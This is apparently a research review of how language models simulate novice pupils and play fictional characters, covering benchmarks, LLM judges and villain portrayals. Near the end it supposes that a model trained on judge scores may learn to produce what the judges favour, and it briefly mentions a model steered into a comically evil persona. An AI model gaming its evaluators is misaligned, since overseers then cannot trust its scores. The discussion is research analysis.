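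In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied conversations in which human teachers practised on simulated pupils. They chose 130 conversations that each contained at least one departure from the pupil's assigned profile. In the subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the departures showed knowledge the pupil should not have had. A smaller share showed too much self-awareness, as when the pupil recognised its own misconception.

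The researchers then replayed some of these failures. On the subtraction cases, GPT-5.3, which had originally played the pupil, failed again in 61.7% of attempts when given only the teacher's last question, and in 70 to 90% when also given the earlier conversation. The selection of cases partly explains this difference, since the researchers had picked ones where this model failed during a conversation. But most of the other models also failed least often when given only the last question. A test with single questions can therefore make a simulated pupil look better than it is.

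Real novices also repeat their mistakes. *BEAGLE* (2026) reports that the same type of error recurred in only 7.8% of runs with an ordinary language model, which quickly found and fixed its errors. The rate rose to 86.2% in a system that withheld some feedback from the model and made it carry out flawed plans without correcting them.

### Why do models make poor novices?

According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned. Its expert knowledge goes on shaping its reasoning even when it plays a beginner. Another explanation is that post-training rewards correct answers so consistently that a model gives them even when a prompt asks for mistakes. (Training against harmful content might make villains hard to play in the same way.)

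Yeltekin and Bauer's own experiment counts against a strong version of the first explanation. They gave 13 models 60 questions about what short Python programs do, and described a misconception that each model should adopt. For example, one program checks the first item of a list only if the list is not empty. A beginner who believes that Python always carries out both checks would expect an error when the list is empty. Claude Opus 5 answered all 60 questions correctly without a role, and gave the misconception's answer 96.7% of the time when told to adopt it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the misconception's answer 95.0% of the time.

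A model that can answer correctly can therefore still give the wrong answer. The arithmetic network of Joshi and colleagues is further evidence of this, since it seemed to compute both the true and the false answer and then choose between them. But Yeltekin and Bauer's task is much easier than playing a pupil. The prompt states the faulty rule, the wrong answer is among the options, and half of the items are true-or-false questions, where any mistake counts as a success.

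Yeltekin and Bauer also found some support for the second explanation. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a model trained especially on code, adopted the misconception in 45.0% of cases, compared with 86.7% for the general Qwen3 model of the same size. Its written reasoning began from the misconception and then turned to solving the problem. The researchers attribute this to training on large amounts of correct code. The Qwen2.5 results were less consistent. The coding model adopted the misconception slightly less often than the general model at 14 billion parameters (55.0% compared with 61.7%), but more often at 7 billion (53.4% compared with 38.3%).

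Do and colleagues showed that further training can change the behaviour without removing any knowledge. They fine-tuned models on examples of pupils who changed their answers only after relevant feedback, which raised the selective flip score by up to 0.56. If knowledge of the right answer were the main obstacle, the training should not have worked so well. Xu and colleagues also generally found fewer failures in more capable models, which fits poorly with the first explanation because these models have more knowledge to set aside. More reasoning effort did not help, though. In conversations, GPT-5.5 failed slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

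There may be a third cause, which none of these experiments isolates. In written dialogues between a teacher and a pupil, the pupil probably tends to understand after being corrected, because the author wants to explain something. A model that has learned this pattern would drop the misconception after any correction, even if it could easily set its knowledge aside and had never been rewarded for correct answers.

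Testing base models could help to separate these explanations, but both Do and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested only post-trained models. An experimenter could give the base and post-trained versions of a model a worksheet on which a pupil has made the same subtraction error several times, and measure the probabilities of 63, 57 and 53 as the next answer. If the base model favoured 63 and the post-trained version favoured 57, post-training would be the likely cause. If both favoured 57, the problem would already exist in the base model. Adding a teacher's correction to the worksheet would test whether the base model predicts that pupils will accept it.

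Another test is to remove a model's knowledge. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with training that makes a model lose what it has learned about a subject. If such a model played a beginner much better than one fine-tuned to stay in character, that would support the first explanation. But this training only removes knowledge, and a model that can no longer subtract would still need the pupil's faulty rule to answer 63.

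## Playing fictional heroes and villains

Researchers can check a model's imitation of a fictional character against the original novel or script, but this text is often in the model's training data, along with summaries and fan discussions. A model that plays Harry Potter well may therefore be repeating what it has learned about him instead of working out how a boy with his history would speak. It would need to work out a character's speech from their history to play someone who appears in no book. Demand for such characters is large. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 report that Character.AI, a service for chatting with characters, had over 25 million monthly users and 18 million characters.

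### How a role-play benchmark works

A typical role-play benchmark gives the model a character profile, followed by a scene, some earlier dialogue or a question, and asks for the character's reply. The profile may cover the character's life, personality and way of speaking. Some systems also look up passages about the character's past and add them to the prompt. People or an LLM judge score the reply, usually on whether it matches the character's knowledge, speaking style and personality, and whether the character stays consistent.

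Other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. In LifeChoice, for example, the model picks the decision that a character makes in a novel. The answers are easy to score, but recognising a character's decision is a different skill from writing the character's lines.

Researchers who score free replies have to define what makes a good one, and their definition can favour exaggeration. In the RoleAgentBench benchmark, the judge is told to favour replies with a more distinctive speaking style and more of the character's knowledge and memories, "the richer, the better". An exaggerated portrayal of a quiet or secretive character could therefore score higher than a faithful one.

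### Removing the character's name

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) used two existing benchmarks to test how much models rely on recognising a famous character. CharacterEval has 77 characters and about 8,000 questions in Chinese. A scoring model trained for the benchmark rates each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accurate knowledge and fitting behaviour. RoleAgentBench has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. On this benchmark, GPT-4o mini compares two replies to the same question in both orders, and a reply wins only if the model picks it both times.

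The researchers replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, so a profile might say that the anonymous character's friends include Ron and Hermione. They put the name back before scoring. The table gives the average of CharacterEval's five scores for fidelity to the character.

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
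| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's loss was statistically significant, and Llama's score rose slightly. On RoleAgentBench, the judge chose the replies written with the name more often than those written without it.

A model given the character's name can use both the profile and what it learned about the character in pre-training, but if the name is removed, it should have only the profile. In the mixture formula, a famous name puts nearly all the probability on one speaker the model has already learned about, while a description spreads it over every speaker who fits. A large drop in performance without the name would therefore show that the model had been relying on recall. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the profile may contain everything needed or the model may have identified the character anyway.

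Models probably recognized the anonymous character in this experiment, because the prompt still named all the others. In one example, the anonymous Draco Malfoy still mocks Longbottom over the Remembrall and calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may identify characters from such clues. Their figures could therefore understate how much models rely on recall.

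GPT-4o's score for accurate knowledge fell by only 0.04, while its score for fitting behaviour fell by 0.23, which is also not what we would expect from lost memories. The profile and dialogue may have supplied the facts, so that the model used its memory mainly for the character's manner. The placeholder may also have made the prompt look like a form to fill in rather than a story, which could lead to less vivid writing. An invented name would avoid this second problem.

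*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) reports a renaming test of this kind on newer models. The researchers gave the characters invented names and changed their aliases and any titles that contained a name, but kept ranks, relationships and dialogue the same. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about scenes. This shows that familiar names help models interpret characters, but the test didn't measure how much they help models play them.

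### What a personality type adds

Peng and Chen also tried to improve the anonymous portrayals by adding each character's Myers–Briggs type, a four-letter code such as INTJ that classifies people on four either-or scales, one of which is introversion or extraversion. They obtained the types in three ways: the model filled in a personality questionnaire in character, another model inferred the type from the first model's in-character interview answers, or the researchers took the type from a website where fans vote on it.

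For the 43 CharacterEval characters listed on that website, GPT-4o's fidelity score rose from 2.80 to 2.98 with the questionnaire, 2.96 with the interview and 2.88 with the fans' votes. Gemini's score rose by at most 0.04, and Llama's fell by about 0.01. Only GPT-4o clearly improved on this measure, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across models.

Adding a personality type raised GPT-4o's score by more than removing the name had lowered it, although the two figures cover different sets of characters. But the type probably did not restore the information lost with the name. When the model filled in the questionnaire itself, it used the same profile, so the type added no new information about the character. Most of the improvement was in behaviour (from 2.54 to 3.34) and variety of expression (from 2.02 to 2.94), while accuracy of knowledge fell from 3.02 to 2.92.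 The type seems to have led GPT-4o to write more gestures and emotion. It might have the same effect with a named character, but the researchers did not test this.

Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter books also preferred Gemini's replies with a personality type, but they often disagreed about individual replies. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

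Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The students' kappa was 0.31 for general replies and 0.42 for summaries. If well-informed readers disagree this much about whether a reply suits a character, no automatic score can match all their ratings.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

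How faithfully a model portrays a character may depend more on the character's morals than on the character's fame. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compared the effects of familiarity, profile structure and moral disposition, and found that disposition was the main obstacle to a faithful portrayal.

The most detailed evidence on morals comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Moral RolePlay benchmark. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign a moral level and a list of traits to each character in a large collection of scenes from novels. They then selected 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level. They told each model they tested that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and had it continue the story. The table shows the average scores for all the models.

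| Level | Description | Share of full collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and altruistic, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily being malicious | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Seek to harm others or cause chaos, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

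Scores fall most, by 0.43, between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains score only 0.09 lower than egoists, so the main difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than malice. The rarity of villains in fiction can't explain this drop, because egoists are more common in the collection than paragons.

To produce the scores, LLM judges listed every way in which a portrayal contradicted the character and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a character is

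$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the sum of these ratings, $D_m$ is the highest of them and $T$ is the number of turns in which the character speaks. One of the scenes pits Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, against a paranoid king. In GLM-4.6's version, the judge found one fault in Maeve, rated 4, so her score before the bonus for turns is 5 − 2 − 0.4, or 2.6. Claude Opus 4.1 had her give away a secret (5) and snarl with rage (3), which leaves 5 − 4 − 0.5, or 0.5.

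In the formula, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains corresponds to about one point of severity per character, or to four turns of dialogue. If models give villains shorter parts than heroes, the bonus for turns could account for some of the gap.

Characters with negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Yi and colleagues observed that models often replaced scheming with open aggression. For example, Claude turned the meeting between Maeve and the king into a shouting match.

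Across the 18 models and model versions tested, skill at playing villains was almost unrelated to general ability as a chatbot, as measured by Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.04. GLM-4.6 had the highest villain score (2.96) but was tenth on Arena. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena and came 14th for villains. However, the researchers had picked models with high Arena scores, and a narrow range of ability tends to hide a correlation. A test that included much weaker models might show a stronger link.

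### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, which discourages a model from deceiving and manipulating people. This is plausible, and it resembles one explanation for why models play weak pupils badly, which is that post-training consistently rewards correct answers. But the experiment does not test the idea directly, because all the models were post-trained chatbots and the researchers did not compare any of them with its base model or with a version with less safety training.

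The paper's indirect evidence is that Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, rank much lower for playing villains than on Arena. But reputation is a rough measure of safety training, and the ranking does not show how much worse each model plays villains than heroes. The paper's detailed results show this for some models. The scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.64 to 0.81 from paragons to villains, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. Grok 4 Fast's scores fell by 0.72 to 0.75, though the paper does not single it out as strictly trained. DeepSeek V3.1's scores fell somewhat less, by 0.55 to 0.61.

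The results for individual traits also only partly fit the explanation. Loyalty does not conflict with safety training, yet loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Suspicious and paranoid villains had higher penalties (both 3.47) than manipulative ones (3.39). Each penalty applies to a whole character, who usually has several traits, so these figures can't show which trait the model played badly.

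An alternative explanation is that deceit is hard to write. A manipulative character says one thing while pursuing another, so the model must keep a hidden plan consistent throughout the scene. A violent bully is much simpler to write. The villain with the lowest penalty was Monsieur Bamatabois, a cruel and sarcastic man in *Les Misérables* (0.28), and the violent, impulsive Francis Begbie of *Trainspotting* was also among the easiest (1.29). Safety training should discourage violence too, so these results favour the alternative explanation, but they cover too few characters to be conclusive.

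*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* gives the safety explanation better support. It reports that the alignment stage after supervised fine-tuning substantially widened the gap between how well models play moral and immoral characters, because it made the words needed for immoral ones less likely. Strengthening the suppressed traits while the model was writing, without retraining it, narrowed the gap considerably. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from post-training, and the model retains the ability to play immoral characters. However, if the alignment stage widened the gap, some gap already existed before it.

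Models can also express a villain's values when the format is simple. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 filled in a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters and gave low scores to care and fairness. As with o1, which sounded like a weak pupil but answered like a strong one, success on one part of a portrayal does not guarantee success on another. (The comically evil character that GPT-4o became under steering with the toxic persona feature had the opposite fault, since it was bad without being subtle.)

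Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a base model and its post-trained version play the same characters, including heroes who deceive for a good cause. If deceit is hard to write, both versions should play all deceivers badly, including the heroes. If safety training is the main cause, the post-trained version should play selfish and malicious characters much worse than the base model does.

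The judge model is another weakness, because the paper does not name it or report a comparison of its scores with human ratings. If the judge had safety training, it might simplify villains in the same way as the models it grades. It flagged Claude's Maeve as too crude, so it doesn't simply reward aggression. But it may treat complexity as inconsistency. It deducted 4 points from GLM-4.6 because the paranoid king admitted to being bored, and another 4 because Maeve impersonated the king's brother, which it called reckless, although in the novel she tries to seduce the king by taking the form of two other women.

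The finding also needs repeating on current models. All the models in the ranking date from 2025 or earlier, and the best at playing villains, GLM-4.6, already scored more than a third of a point higher than most Claude models, so the problem may have become smaller since. Reasoning before answering did not improve villain scores in the seven models tested both ways, which averaged 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

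### The right character for the point in the story

Characters in novels change, which a single moral level or personality type doesn't capture. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *ARCANE* whether models portray a character correctly at a particular point in the story. They used a language model to extract 570 character arcs for 87 characters in 19 novels. An arc follows one aspect of a character, such as a value or a relationship, through several phases. One of Harry Potter's arcs runs from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them.

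The model answers the same question at each phase of the character's story. In one of Harry's scenarios, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks for help. Harry should refuse early in the story, hesitate later, and agree by the end. A model that always plays a generous Harry would sound like him but give the wrong answer in the early phase. The benchmark has 4,854 such questions, set in scenes from the novel, in new situations in the same world, or in a different world.

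The researchers tested six models on five novels and varied the information in the prompt. An LLM judge compared the character's actions and thoughts with reference answers for each phase, and checked whether those actions and thoughts changed in the right direction over the story. The table gives overall scores out of 100. "Best other context" is the highest score achieved with chapter summaries, retrieved passages or either of two formats taken from earlier benchmarks.

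| Model | Name and chapter only | Best other context | Character arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.7 | 47.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 32B trained on arcs | 49.9 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 8B trained on arcs | 43.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 |

The arc helped every model. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 0.5 points in scenes from the novel, where retrieved passages already contain the answer, but by 5.2 points in new situations in the same world and 7.7 points in other worlds. In the last two cases, the model has to generalise because the novel doesn't show what the character would do. On two less popular novels, the arc raised the six models' scores by 3.8 to 12.5 points over the best other context. This fits the idea that a description matters more when a model knows less about the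 character, but two novels are too few to confirm it.

When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3 32B only the name of a character's arc, the number of the current phase and a short label for that phase, the models scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full text. Another character's arc in the same format helped much less. The two models could apparently infer how a forgiving Harry behaves when they were told only that he had reached the forgiving phase.

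The label may instead have given away part of the answer. The same automatic process produced both the arcs and the reference answers, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a novel may allow other accounts of how a character changes. Human annotators reviewed the arcs for the five test novels, and at least two of the three annotators accepted 205 of the 223 candidates. This makes the arcs defensible readings, but a model that gave a different but equally good reading would still lose points.

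### In character or merely plausible

A reply can suit the situation and read well but not fit the persona. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice this, using sets of replies where the correct match is known. The personas are simple, such as a highly agreeable person. In the easy set, the judge sees a reply paired with its correct trait and with the opposite trait. In the hard set, each correct match appears with two similar but incorrect ones, such as a reply written for a different trait in the same situation.

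The usual method is to ask a judge for one overall rating from 1 to 5. The researchers' alternative, PRISM, asks separately about three aspects of a reply: what it tries to do, how it treats the other person, and its style of language. For each aspect, the judge model gives probabilities to three descriptions, of which one fits the persona, one is neutral and one does not fit. The final score is the average probability of the description that fits:

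$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(q_{\text{task}} + q_{\text{stance}} + q_{\text{style}}\right)$$

Suppose an agreeable person's reply has a helpful aim (0.9) and fairly gentle wording (0.6), but treats the listener coldly (0.3). The score is 0.6, and the three parts show that the problem is the coldness. With only a single overall rating, the reply might score well for its helpful aim, and the coldness might go unnoticed.

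The table shows results on the hard set. The stricter measure in the first column requires the match to score higher than both near misses, so a tie counts as a failure. The second column compares the match with one near miss at a time and counts a tie as half a success.

| Judge and method | Match scores above both near misses | Match scores above one near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, overall rating | 3.9% | 58.3% |
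| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5, overall rating | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4, overall rating | 44.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4, overall rating with reasoning | 46.6% | 79.1% |

In the first column, PRISM with the older Qwen2.5 scores far higher than GPT-5.4, and much of this gap comes from ties. A five-value scale produces many ties, while probabilities almost never do. Llama's 3.9% is far below the 33% that random rankings without ties would achieve, so its overall ratings must have tied very often. When ties count as half, GPT-5.4 is less than 2 points behind PRISM with Qwen2.5. The improvement within the same model is more convincing, at 9 points for Qwen2.5 and 18 for Llama.

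Even so, GPT-5.4 preferred a near miss or couldn't decide in a meaningful share of cases, although it scored 98.5% on the easy set. Some near misses may be acceptable portrayals, since an agreeable reply can also suit an extravert. Li and colleagues also found that direct ratings shifted noticeably when they changed the scale from five points to seven. PRISM is more stable, but it needs access to the judge's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

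### Ordinary people in changing scenes

Famous characters are often more extreme than real people. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how models play ordinary people. They built 1,000 personas from public blog posts, with private details replaced, and had a language model write a profile of each person's background, personality, values, interests and experiences.

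The tested model plays one of these people in a scene with two or three other characters. Qwen3 32B plays the others and directs the scene, deciding who reacts and updating the situation after each turn. It ends the scene once the main character has revealed enough of the five parts of the profile. Three LLM judges score the result on eight qualities, including accurate knowledge, emotional expression and adaptability. If they disagree strongly, each gives its reasons and a fourth model decides.

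GPT-5.1 had the highest average score (3.96), just ahead of GPT-4.1 (3.95) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.90). The smallest Qwen3 model scored 3.09. The differences at the top are within the variation between runs, and each run used only ten personas.

These scores measure plausibility more than accuracy. The judges can check whether a reply contradicts the profile, but they have no record of what the blogger would have said in the invented scene. The rule for ending a scene may also favour replies that discuss values and the past more than a real person would. For a stricter test, researchers could leave some of the original blog posts out of the profile, have the model describe the same events, and compare the two accounts.

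### How well do LLM judges agree with people?

All these experiments rely on automatic scoring, and a judge that doesn't know a character can't tell whether a portrayal is accurate. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested models on a more basic ability, identifying who is speaking in passages from novels, scripts and transcripts. It concluded that models were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play and that better reasoning helped more than training on role-play.

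Other studies compared judges' scores directly with people's. *CPO* (2025) compared them on pairs of in-character dialogues, *From Facts to Insights* (2026) on replies by agents with a memory of past events, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) on long conversations, where a persona may drift.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *CPO* | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9% of pairs on which all five people agreed |
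| *From Facts to Insights* | GPT-5.1 | Correlation of 0.82 and 0.84 with two people, who correlated at 0.88 with each other |
| Shi and colleagues | Three judges together | Correlation of 0.68 |
| Shi and colleagues | Each judge alone | Correlation of 0.33, 0.48 and 0.67 |
| *Persistent Personas?*, whole dialogues | One LLM judge | Same rating in 64% of cases, within one point in 94% |
| *Persistent Personas?*, questions about the role | One LLM judge | Kappa of 0.44 |

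The results differ partly because the tasks and measures differ. Random guessing would get half of the pairs in the first row right, so a judge that reaches 73.9% still makes many mistakes on cases that people find clear. Agreement within one point on a five-point scale is easy to reach if most ratings are 3 or 4. A high correlation shows that a judge ranks replies much as people do, but the judge could still score all of them too high.

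Combining the three judges in *PersonaArena* helped only slightly overall. Together they reached 0.683, while the best of them reached 0.669 alone. For behavioural coherence, that judge did better alone (0.54) than with the others (0.42). Judges also disagree with each other, and in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three LLM judges' ratings of role-play had a kappa of only 0.47.

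Some checks overstate how well judges agree with humans. Song and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between their judge and human scores, but the annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. In a separate check of 70 verdicts, most annotators found the verdict plausible in 87.1% of cases. Plausibility is a weaker standard than agreement, because people may accept a score they would not have given themselves.

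Errors in judging become more serious when researchers train models on the scores. After Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on highly rated scenes, its average score rose by about 28%, above that of GPT-4.1. The model may have become better at playing characters, but it may also have learned to produce what its judges score highly. Song and colleagues reduced this risk by evaluating their trained model with a different judge from the one used in training, and they report results from three judges. Scores for the qualities rewarded in training rose by about 9 points with all three. Scores for whether the character changed correctly over the story, which training had not rewarded, rose by 5.7 points with one judge and fell by 5.0 and 5.8 points with the other two.
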